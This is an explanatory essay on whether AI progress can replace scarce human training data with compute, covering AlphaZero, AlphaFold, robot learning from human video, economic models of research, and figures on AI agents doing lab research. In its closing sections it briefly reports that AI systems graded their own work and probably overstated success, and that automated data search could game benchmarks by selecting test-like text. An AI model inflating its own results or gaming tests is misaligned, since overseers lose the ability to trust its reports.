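DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by learning from human games. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that nobody had found good rules of thumb for judging Go positions, so the program had to learn from data. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. DeepMind then extended this method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with AlphaZero.

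*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that started with the rules of each game and a network that played at random. Before each move, the program ran 800 simulations of how the game might continue, guided by the network's estimates of which moves were good. At the end of the game, the rules determined who had won. Training then adjusted the network to predict the result better and to favour the moves that the simulations had favoured. The improved network played the next games, so the training data improved along with the program.

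| Game | Games of self-play | Training time | Time taken to overtake an earlier program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 4 hours (Stockfish) |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Under 2 hours (Elmo) |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 8 hours (the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol) |

AlphaZero won 28 games of a 100-game chess match against Stockfish and drew the other 72. It had also rediscovered the 12 most popular human openings.

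About 5,000 chips produced the data by playing games, while 64 newer chips trained the network. A chess game took less than four seconds of one chip's time. If pairs of people had played the 44 million games instead, at an hour per game, they would have needed 88 million hours, or a year of full-time work for about 45,000 people.

This worked because the rules specify exactly what follows from any move and who has won. Self-play also kept the difficulty about right, because AlphaZero always had an opponent as good as itself. Developers of language models have to look for tasks that are hard but not impossible. People designed AlphaZero's algorithm but didn't have to supply any games.

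### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Scientists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but finding the shape of one protein takes months or years of laboratory work. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that around 100,000 different proteins had known structures, compared with billions of known sequences. Scientists had collected the structures in the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive.

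If each structure took one person a year, the archive represents 100,000 years of skilled work. If each year cost an illustrative $100,000, including equipment, the total would be $10 billion. Training AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, took about 11 days on 128 processor cores. DeepMind got the results of that laboratory work for free, much as language-model developers got text from the web.

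AlphaFold also used protein sequences whose shapes were unknown. Related sequences contain clues about shape, because positions that tend to change together across a family of proteins are often close together in the folded protein. Accuracy fell substantially when AlphaFold had fewer than about 30 related sequences, and removing two large sequence collections lowered its average score by 6.1 points out of 100.

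DeepMind then used the model's own predictions as training data. The researchers trained a first model, had it predict structures for 355,993 sequences, and kept the high-confidence predictions. They trained a new model from scratch, drawing 75 percent of its examples from these predictions and 25 percent from the archive. The new model was given only parts of the proteins and fewer related sequences, so it had to learn to predict the same structures from less information. The procedure improved accuracy considerably. As in the better experiments with synthetic text, the original data stayed in the mixture. The archive alone was already enough to train an accurate model.

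In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold's median error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next-best team's was 2.8 ångströms. Rival teams could use the same public archive, so DeepMind's advantage probably came mostly from better methods. Jumper and colleagues credit a design that builds in knowledge of geometry and physics, which lets the network learn more from limited data. Research labour therefore made up for some of the missing data.

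*Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that decades of experiments had covered only 17 percent of the amino acids in human proteins. *AI-Driven Deep Learning Techniques in Protein Structure Prediction* reports that AlphaFold's public database now has more than 200 million predicted structures, or about 2,000 for every protein in the original experimental archive. But scientists still need an experiment to confirm a prediction, and AlphaFold 2 was much weaker on proteins whose shape depends mainly on contact with other proteins.

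Compute alone could not have produced the archive. Physicists understand the forces that fold a protein, but Jumper and colleagues say that simulating them is impractical even for moderately sized proteins, and that accurate physical models are hard to build.

### Robotics

Robot developers had neither exact rules nor a large archive. They usually collect data by teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely while a computer records the camera images and the robot's movements. *HumanScale* (2026) estimates that all public robot data amounts to about 20,000 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work for one operator. Some companies have similar amounts of private data. The developers of the well-known model π0 used over 10,000 hours of it, according to *Developing Vision-Language-Action Model from Egocentric Videos* (2025). Each operator needs a robot and produces at most one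 hour of data per hour of work, so doubling the data roughly doubles the cost.

Filming people is cheaper, but people have hands instead of grippers, and a video contains no robot commands. *Ego2Robot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns first-person video into robot data. The system tracks the hand's position and treats the thumb and fingertips as the two jaws of a gripper. It then erases the person's arm, works out how a robot arm could make the same movement, and draws that arm into the scene. Filters remove movements that the robot couldn't make and videos that no longer match the task.

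The system produced 18,561 hours of robot data from about 1,940 hours of footage. Most of the increase comes from showing the same actions with 15 different robot bodies. The footage yielded only about 1,237 hours for one body. In a test without robot data in pretraining, using 15 bodies instead of one raised the success rate from 31.7 to 33.5 percent.

The converted data was more useful when combined with real robot data. In a simulator with 50 tasks, pretraining on an equal mix of the two raised the success rate from 62.2 to 68.1 percent in familiar settings and from 50.9 to 53.5 percent in altered ones. Wang and colleagues also tested real robots on putting fruit in a basket, putting blocks in a drawer, folding a towel, sweeping up rubbish and inserting screws. Each task still required 20 teleoperated demonstrations. Mixed pretraining and about seven minutes of new human video per scene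 together raised scores by up to 14 points out of 100.

Lorica (2026) writes in *Something changed in how AI gets fed* that human video is "useful raw material. It is not robot experience". Converting the video into robot training data discards most of what the fingers do. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) reports that erasing a hand from the footage can also alter the object it was holding, and the point of contact is often what a robot most needs to see.

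Researchers disagree about how much robot data an hour of human video can replace. In *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), pretraining on 1,000 hours of human video gave a 48.2 percent success rate in unfamiliar scenes, compared with 45.6 percent for 5,000 hours of robot data. In *HumanNet* (2026), 1,000 hours of human video did only about as well as 100 hours of robot data. For learning individual tasks, *HumanEgo* (2026) reports one comparison in which 30 minutes of human video led to 95 percent success and 30 minutes of teleoperation to 65 percent. One likely reason is that people work faster with their own hands, so an hour of video contains more actions. Wang and colleagues had to slow their footage down by a factor of 1.7 to 4 to match robot speeds.

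Some companies now collect human data on a much larger scale. In November 2025 the robotics company Generalist had 270,000 hours of recordings and was adding over 10,000 a week, according to its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. Recording that much each week would take about 250 people working full time. By the following April, the company had over 500,000 hours. At an illustrative wage of $20 an hour, that time would cost $10 million, a small sum for a large AI developer.

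Generalist's *GEN-1* reports that the resulting model folded boxes, packed phones and serviced robot vacuum cleaners with 99 percent success after about an hour of robot data per task. People wearing low-cost devices recorded the pretraining data, which included no robot data. Models without the pretraining averaged 19 percent, and the company's previous model averaged 64. The new model also benefited from better algorithms and from practising with reinforcement learning, which helped it work faster than the human demonstrations. Some other tasks haven't reached 99 percent.

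Another company, Dyna Robotics, used more than a million hours of first-person video to train its DYNA-2 model. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* reports that, after further training on robot data, the average success rate on 14 tasks was 20 percent with 1,000 hours of video, 28 percent with 10,000, 45 percent with 100,000 and 53 percent with a million. On one task, turning a key in a lockbox, success stayed at zero up to 100,000 hours and then reached 90 percent at a million, so smaller experiments would have suggested that video was useless for that task.

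Robots running Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 picked parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success in November 2026, but 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that DeepMind didn't disclose the number of attempts. Performance still varies a lot between tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives success rates of 93 percent for closing a toolbox and 52 percent for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, two tasks the previous model had never managed.

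Simulation lets robots practise without an operator, but so far it has supplemented real data instead of replacing it. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) combined 7,830 hours of human video with real-robot and simulated data. Simulation let the researchers choose which tasks to cover, while the real data captured delays, hardware limits and physical contact. A simulator can easily get the friction of a screw or the folds of a towel slightly wrong, so a robot trained in it may learn movements that fail in a real room.

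### When compute can fill the gap

Three conditions explain most of the difference between these fields. Compute can replace human data if a computer can score attempts accurately with little compute, and if a simulator can correctly predict what each action would do. With both, a developer can produce as many scored attempts as its compute allows. If either is missing, the developer needs data from people or real-world experiments, but transfer from a more plentiful kind of data can reduce how much.

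| Field | Scoring an attempt | Simulator | Plentiful related data | What filled the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board games | Exact and almost free | Exact | Not needed | Compute |
| Protein structure | Months or years in a laboratory | Too slow and inaccurate | Billions of sequences | Past laboratory work and better methods |
| Robotics | Often needs a real robot | Useful but imperfect | Human video | New recordings and some teleoperation |
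| Mathematics and code | Cheap and usually accurate | Nearly exact for software | Web text and public code | Mostly compute, once tasks exist |
| Office work | Needs rubrics and human checks | Partial copies of software and files | Web text, but few records of the work | Experts and compute |

Mathematics and programming are most like board games, because a computer can check most answers and software behaves in a training environment much as it does in use. But each problem needs its own answer or tests, whereas in chess the same rules determine the result of every possible game.

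Office work is harder to score, as the banking tasks showed, and harder to simulate. Developers can copy a bank's software, but they can't calculate how a client would respond to a proposal the way AlphaZero could calculate the result of a move.

Language models are strongest at transferring what they have learned to new tasks. AlphaZero started with random play, but a pretrained language model has already learned something about almost every job that people have written about. In robotics, similar pretraining has cut the new data needed for some tasks to about an hour. Language models may likewise need few examples of a new task. But transfer in reinforcement learning has been weak so far, so developers may need a few examples of each of very many tasks.

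Board games are a poor guide to how AI can learn facts about the world. Everything that is true about a chess position follows from the rules, so a program with enough compute can in principle work it out. A language model cannot learn through self-play what a new tax law says or which side effects a drug has, because somebody has to write the law down or run the trial.

AlphaFold's success is also hard to repeat across the economy. It needed one large archive for one well-defined problem with measurable answers. Language-model developers want to cover thousands of kinds of work. Many of these have no single right answer, and few have an archive like the Protein Data Bank.

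The robotics results may be too encouraging for a different reason. Robot developers started with so little data that they could increase it tenfold or more by giving people cameras, whereas language-model developers have already used much of the good public text. Labour for robotics is also cheaper, because almost anyone can demonstrate folding a shirt, but only an expert can show how to value a company.

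## If data ran short, would researchers or computers set the pace?

A data shortage wouldn't by itself make progress depend on human researchers. In the usual economic model of research, it lowers the value of researchers and compute by the same proportion, so whichever can better make up for the missing data has the advantage. Researchers may still become more valuable, mainly because companies can add chips faster than they can add skilled people. How much that matters depends on how easily researchers and compute can replace each other, and the main attempt to estimate this from company data gives opposite results under two reasonable assumptions.

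### Sutskever's "age of research"

The best-known argument that researchers would set the pace comes from Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence. In a December 2024 lecture at the NeurIPS conference, reported in Nukta's *Smarter AI will become more unpredictable, ChatGPT creator says* (2024), he argued that compute keeps growing while training data does not, because "we have but one internet". The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says AI is reaching "peak data"* reports the ways forward he suggested: AI agents, synthetic data, and giving models more time to compute before they answer. All of these use more compute, so he was not yet arguing that progress would depend on people.

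He went further in a November 2025 interview with Patel. From 2012 to 2020, he said, researchers tried all sorts of ideas. From 2020 to 2025, companies scaled up a single method, pretraining, because more compute and data reliably produced a better model. That made it a safer investment than telling researchers to invent something. But the data is finite, he said, and companies now have so much compute that he doubts another hundredfold increase would transform the results. He concluded, "So it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers."

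A few days later, Sutskever clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing, according to an update to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025).

In the interview, Sutskever stresses most that models generalise much worse than people. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Evolution might explain this, since our ancestors needed to see and move, but it can't easily explain why people also learn mathematics and programming so well. He concludes that people use some better principle of learning. If developers could copy it, they would get far more out of the same text, and a data shortage would matter much less. He says he has ideas about this but won't describe them, so outsiders can't judge how close he is. One possible obstacle he mentions is that human neurons may do more computation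 than people think, in which case learning from little data might itself take a lot of compute.

The argument that a data shortage would make researchers set the pace starts from the premise that scaling works when compute and data grow together. If data stops growing, each extra chip helps less, and only a new method can change that. Since people invent the methods, progress would depend on how quickly they find new ones.

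This argument has two weak points. First, developers already have methods that turn compute into training material, including reinforcement learning. According to Sutskever, companies reportedly now spend more compute on reinforcement learning than on pretraining. Second, finding a new method also takes compute.

### How much compute does it take to test an idea?

Sutskever thinks compute is no longer the main obstacle to testing ideas, and says there are now more companies than ideas. In the 1990s, researchers with good ideas could only build tiny demonstrations that convinced nobody. But AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network he helped create, needed two graphics chips. No experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64 chips, which he thinks might equal about two of today's.

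Patel replied that the Transformer became the standard design only after other people had tested it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. A laboratory with 50 promising ideas has to find out which one is the next Transformer, and small experiments may not be enough.

Patel's point is hard to rebut. A list of famous ideas that began on a few chips leaves out the ideas that looked just as good at that scale but failed later. Some of the most valuable innovations also show most of their advantage only at large scale. So researchers may need little compute to come up with ideas but a lot to choose between them.

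Sutskever also has a stake in the answer. His company had raised $3 billion in total, while Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever says that much of his rivals' compute goes to serving customers and that their research is split among many products, so the gap in research compute is smaller than it looks. He accepts that compute becomes a big advantage when every company works within the same paradigm. His view therefore implies that a data shortage would favour ideas over compute only if it pushed companies to try something outside that paradigm.

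Unlike chips, ideas also spread between companies, which can learn from rivals' papers, from rumours, or by studying a released model. Epoch AI thinks this probably isn't enough to make up for a tenfold difference in compute, because a follower still has to work out which methods matter and then spend months on its own training run.

### What laboratories use their research compute for

Final training runs take up a small part of what AI companies spend on research and development (R&D) compute. The clearest figures are from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), which compared three companies' R&D compute spending with the estimated cost of training the models they released.

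| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest includes compute for experiments, for generating synthetic data, and for training models that the companies never released, and nobody outside the companies knows the proportions. OpenAI's internal figures reportedly listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. But Epoch AI combined the two because it didn't know how OpenAI distinguished them.

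The percentages are rough. About 40 percent of MiniMax's estimated training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, and without the Hailuo family the company's share drops to about 12 percent. The percentages also measure spending rather than computing operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, while programmers fix bugs or wait for results, so experiments make up a smaller share of the computing than of the spending.

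OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on R&D compute outside its final training runs, nine times what it spent on those runs. That would pay for 900 experiments that each cost a hundredth as much as all the final runs combined. Spending this much suggests that testing ideas takes more than a few chips.

OpenAI's R&D compute spending then rose to a projected $9 billion in 2025, although the final training run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for all purposes in 2026, roughly triple the previous year's budget, but no split between experiments and training is available for that year. AI 2027, a forecast of rapid AI progress, predicts that the leading company will eventually use 35 percent of its compute for experiments and 20 percent to generate synthetic data.

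If companies could skip experiments by learning from the leader, those further behind would probably put a larger share of their compute into final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, so Denain and Wu draw no conclusion from the comparison.

### A formula for research

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity production function. For AI research, it can be written as

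Y = [w × K^r + (1 − w) × L^r]^(1/r)

K is experiment compute, L is research labour, and Y is the pace at which methods improve. All three are measured relative to today, so each starts at 1. The weight w is how much compute matters at the starting point, and the exponent r determines how easily compute and labour can replace each other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r).

With an exponent of −1 and equal weights, research is like a two-week project with one week for thinking and one for waiting while experiments run. Infinitely fast thinkers would still need the week of waiting, so they could only double the pace. An exponent closer to zero means researchers can partly get around the wait, perhaps by designing better experiments or stopping hopeless ones early.

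Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses an exponent of −0.2 as one of its main examples. Raising a very large number to a negative power gives a result close to zero, so with unlimited labour the labour term disappears. Compute is still at 1, and its term is 0.5:

Y = 0.5^(1/−0.2) = 0.5^(−5) = 2^5 = 32

Unlimited researchers could therefore speed up progress by a factor of at most about 30. The table gives the result for other exponents, with compute fixed and equal weights throughout.

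| Exponent | Elasticity | Twice the labour | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.7 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.8 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.47 | 4.6 | 35 | no limit |

The "twice the labour" column is the most relevant one for a company that hires people, and the exponent hardly changes its values. Doubling the research staff speeds progress by about 40 percent in every row except the first and last, which are close to that. The exponent makes a large difference only when labour grows a hundredfold or more. No company could achieve that by hiring, but the difference matters a great deal for AI systems that do research.

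The cap also depends heavily on the weights. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of developing models. If companies spend sensibly, an input's weight should roughly match its share of spending, which would give compute a weight of two thirds. The cap is then (2/3)^(−5), or 7.6 instead of 32.

Estimates of the exponent come mostly from other industries. Forethought puts economists' estimates between −1.2 and −0.15. Researchers at Epoch AI, for example, had borrowed an elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing, which corresponds to an exponent of about −0.4 and a cap of about 6.

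Forethought gives several reasons for distrusting these borrowed numbers. The underlying studies mostly cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, and the table shows that very different exponents give nearly the same result in that range. Estimates over longer periods are closer to zero, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise around whatever they have most of. Factory studies also count workers without allowing for much better ones. When eight AI researchers were asked how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as the best at their company instead of average, their median answer was six times.

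Forethought guesses that the exponent for AI research lies between −0.2 and 0, largely because it thinks caps below 10 are implausible, given how many ways a huge number of brilliant researchers could save compute. It describes the essay as a rough research note, and someone who found a low cap believable would have little reason to change their mind.

### What a data shortage does to researchers and compute

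The formula can be extended to include data. Let D be the amount of useful training data, give all three inputs equal weights, and keep the exponent at −0.2:

Y = [(K^r + L^r + D^r)/3]^(1/r)

Y now stands for AI progress in general. This is a simplification, because data helps to train the model and isn't used up in research as compute is in an experiment. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, data affects a model's capabilities directly and research only indirectly. But the simple version is enough to show how a data shortage would affect progress.

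With ten times the compute and no change in the other inputs, progress is [(10^(−0.2) + 1 + 1)/3]^(−5), or about 1.9, times as fast. The other rows are calculated in the same way.

| Compute | Researchers | Useful data | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | same | same | 1.9 |
| same | 10 times | same | 1.9 |
| 10 times | 10 times | same | 4.1 |
| 10 times | 10 times | 10 times | 10 |
| 10 times | same | 3 times | 2.8 |
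| same | 10 times | 3 times | 2.8 |

If compute, research staff and data all grow tenfold, so does progress. If data stays fixed while the other two grow tenfold, progress grows only 4.1-fold. At that point, an extra chip adds about a third of what it would have added if data had grown too, and an extra researcher's contribution is reduced by exactly the same factor.

So scarce data alone wouldn't make progress depend mainly on human ideas again. Researchers would also have to be better than compute at making up for the missing data. The last two rows of the table show how large an advantage that ability would give. If a tenfold increase in compute also made the existing data go three times as far, progress would rise to 2.8 instead of 1.9. If researchers were the ones who could stretch the data, they would have that advantage instead.

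The pace would seem to depend on both, because researchers have to find ways to replace data with compute, and the amount of compute then limits how much data can be replaced. Researchers found that much stronger weight decay makes repeated text more useful, and that training on rewritten pages can work better than repeating the originals. Each discovery took some research labour once, but applying it mostly takes compute, to train larger models or generate more rewrites.

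Researchers may also have easy gains left to find, because they had little reason to look for them while text was plentiful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly suggests that the field may have developed methods that need ever larger training runs because companies kept making larger runs, and that a lasting shortage of compute would lead people to develop different methods. It also cites an argument that most algorithmic progress already works like extra data, which would mean that data never becomes a serious bottleneck. But that evidence comes from years when developers were also adding more text, so it doesn't show how far better methods can go without more text.

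The formula also suggests that a data shortage would slow progress gradually rather than stop it suddenly. According to estimates collected in the same paper, staff at leading AI companies grows two- to threefold a year, and the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold. If compute and researchers both tripled every year while useful data stayed fixed, progress would double in the first year, instead of tripling, and grow only 1.6-fold in the fifth year. By then, one percent more data would help three times as much as one percent more compute or one percent more researchers.

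Staff can't triple every year for long, though. If compute grows fivefold a year and staff only twofold, the value of an extra researcher relative to an extra unit of compute roughly triples each year (2.5^1.2 ≈ 3). The amount of data doesn't affect this result, so research labour could become the scarce input even if developers had all the text they wanted.

### Evidence from four AI companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure the trade-off between researchers and compute. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

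Their method relies on prices. If wages rise compared with the cost of compute, a company that can easily replace people with compute will buy a lot more compute for each employee. A company that can't will barely change the ratio. In a company that minimises its costs,

ln(K/L) = constant + elasticity × ln(wage/price of compute)

Whitfill and Wu first estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and ordinary research compute at 2.58. At that value, a 10 percent rise in wages relative to the price of compute goes with about 28 percent more compute per employee. Labour and compute would then be good substitutes, and a shortage of either wouldn't cap progress.

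They then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, those close in size to a company's biggest training runs, that the company had enough compute to run. As AI models grow, each such experiment needs more compute. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

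Both results describe the same fall in the share of spending that went to wages. In the first, compute got much cheaper and companies bought so much more of it that its share rose, as happens when compute and labour are substitutes. In the second, the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages but companies kept paying for the experiments, as happens when the two are complements.

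| Variation | Using ordinary compute | Using near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different way of calculating compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to correct for bias | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar across these checks. That is true of the second column, but the first is less stable. An elasticity of 0.89 is below one, which makes labour and compute complements rather than substitutes. With equal weights, it would cap the gain from unlimited labour at about 325 times. That cap is very high, and the estimate is too uncertain to rule out there being no cap, but the switch to complements shows how much the conclusion depends on a choice about prices.

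A bigger problem with the data is that Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute. They assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. If final runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute that year, everything else came to nine times training compute, or 27 times their figure. A constant error wouldn't bias the estimate, because it would only shift the constant in the equation, but a changing ratio would. OpenAI's ratio seems to have changed in 2025, when its R&D spending rose and its flagship training run shrank.

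The assumption weakens the second version most. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so we can't learn from the data what happens when a company runs more of them. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong". They also point out that taking the size of training runs into account changed the elasticity, which shouldn't have happened if the first version were correct.

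The staff figures include everyone from researchers to salespeople, and many of the wages are estimates based on job advertisements and similar sources. A more basic problem is that compute became cheaper, wages rose and training runs grew over the same few years, so it is hard to separate their effects with data from four companies.

Forethought had already disputed that near-frontier experiments are the bottleneck to progress. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of such experiments anyone could run has fallen over the past decade. If they were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it apparently hasn't. This is a good argument against an elasticity of zero, but it is weaker than it looks. Some of the measured progress came from older innovations whose advantage grew as companies scaled up, which could have hidden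 a slowdown in new ones.

Neither version includes data. The companies could get most of their text for almost nothing throughout the period, so their spending can't show whether they would turn to researchers or to compute if they ran out of text.

### What companies could measure

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026 with Whitfill and Wu among its co-authors, calls the pair's findings inconclusive. Their two versions differ on whether research needs more experiment compute as training runs get larger, which is still unclear. The paper also notes that companies don't publish how fast their own methods are improving, or how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI models to help with the work. It found almost no figures for data purchases and none for running AI models to help with research.

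A company could best test this by giving its research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute and comparing their progress, but that would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

The survey could help to establish the weights but would probably reveal little about the exponent. In the formula with equal weights, doubling the researchers raises progress by 40 percent if the exponent is −0.2 and by 41 percent if it is zero, and no manager can guess that precisely. Asking about a hundredfold increase would separate the two cases much better, though the answers would be more speculative. The survey also has no question about data. Managers could say how much they would gain from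 twice as much good training data, and whether they would rather have that or twice the compute. Their answers would test the data wall more directly than anything in the companies' accounts.

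## Could AI do the human work that a data shortage calls for?

AI can already do some of this work. Agents at OpenAI and Anthropic write code, run experiments and repair broken software, while people still set research priorities and check results. If AI systems took over the rest, a developer short of researchers or data workers would need more chips instead of more staff. The evidence that they could is strongest for tasks a computer can check, including much of the work of improving a dataset, and much weaker for deciding which research is worth doing.

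### How much research AI does

In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Kind of task | Earlier success rate | Latest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
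| Monitoring training runs for problems | not given | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code for running and serving models | not given | 25% (August to October) |

In an earlier report from September, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI had an AI agent judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This probably overstates how well the agents did, because it is easier to tell whether a program runs than whether an analysis is sound. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that report needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI updated its method for the November figures.

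OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 79 percent of monitoring tasks and 25 percent of serving tasks. If monitoring rises from a quarter of the delegated tasks to half, the average success rate rises from 39 to 52 percent even though the agents haven't improved.

Anthropic estimated that AI led 26 percent of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

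Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervised. It at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of it fully on its own. An obvious weakness is that Claude rated its own contribution. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures.

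OpenAI's 46 percent and Anthropic's 26 percent aren't comparable. A researcher who delegates two small tasks a week and sees one succeed would contribute a 50 percent success rate to OpenAI's measure, even though AI did very little of that week's work. Anthropic's measure covers all the work and weights each task by the human time it takes.

### Has research become faster?

OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute or 40 percent of its staff. If both losses would slow a team equally, the research formula with an exponent of zero gives compute a weight of about 0.59 and people a weight of about 0.41:

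0.7^0.59 ≈ 0.6^0.41 ≈ 0.81

Without the agents, a team's progress would then be 19 percent lower, which means that the agents make the team about 23 percent faster. This estimate is very rough because the trade was hypothetical and the formula is simple, but it suggests that researchers still value compute somewhat more than colleagues.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found a larger effect at Anthropic. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving on clearly defined benchmark tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses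 that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Progress speeds up less than labour does, because experiments still need compute. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, includes a guess that research labour would have to become about five times faster to double the overall pace. For labour five times faster, the formula with equal weights and an exponent of −0.2 gives almost the same overall speedup, 2.1 times.

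Anthropic had estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it was seeing. Redwood Research interprets this as labour becoming about 40 times faster, and doubts that such a speedup would only double the pace. With the same exponent, the formula gives progress 4.5 times as fast. Anthropic's estimate would fit an exponent of about −1, at which even unlimited labour can only double the pace. They disagree mainly about how far good researchers can make up for a shortage of compute, and company data hasn't settled that question.

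### Could AI find better datasets?

In small experiments, better datasets have contributed more to training efficiency since 2019 than better model designs. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that automated researchers could make many of these improvements by trial and error. An agent can write a new filter for web pages, train one small model on the filtered text and another on the original, and compare their scores. The agent doesn't need much insight if it can try thousands of filters. Part of the job is watching training runs, which OpenAI's agents already do fairly well.

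Compute would then limit how many filters the agents could test. One percent of Grok 4's compute would be enough for about 1.6 million training runs of 3 × 10^18 FLOP, the size used in the main comparison of old and new datasets. But small runs can be misleading, because strict filtering seems to help small models more than large ones. If each test instead trained an eight-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, the same compute would be enough for only about 100 runs.

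An automated search for training data would also select anything that raises the test score, including text that merely resembles the test. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a more general version of this problem, in which AI systems get better at optimising research benchmarks without getting better at most economically valuable work. Choosing tests that represent useful work may therefore remain a human job for longer than finding data that raises scores on them.

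### Could AI build the tasks and graders?

AI already builds software training tasks on a large scale. It built tasks for Alibaba's models from GitHub fixes, but programmers had already written the bug reports and solutions. The automatic method for making company-valuation tasks similarly relied on forecasts by professional analysts. In both cases, AI assembled the tasks using a standard that people had supplied for judging the answers.

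AI graders can do poorly without such a standard. One was poor at scoring financial models when it had no detailed rubric. An AI that could write a rubric as good as an expert's would remove a large part of the human work.

Forethought is optimistic that AI could do this work, because it is often easier to create a hard problem and check the answer than to solve the problem. For example, an AI agent can hide a bug in a working program and ask another model to find it. The agent knows the answer because it put the bug there. It is harder to create and check a task like writing a proposal to a client, because the agent would first have to know what makes a proposal good.

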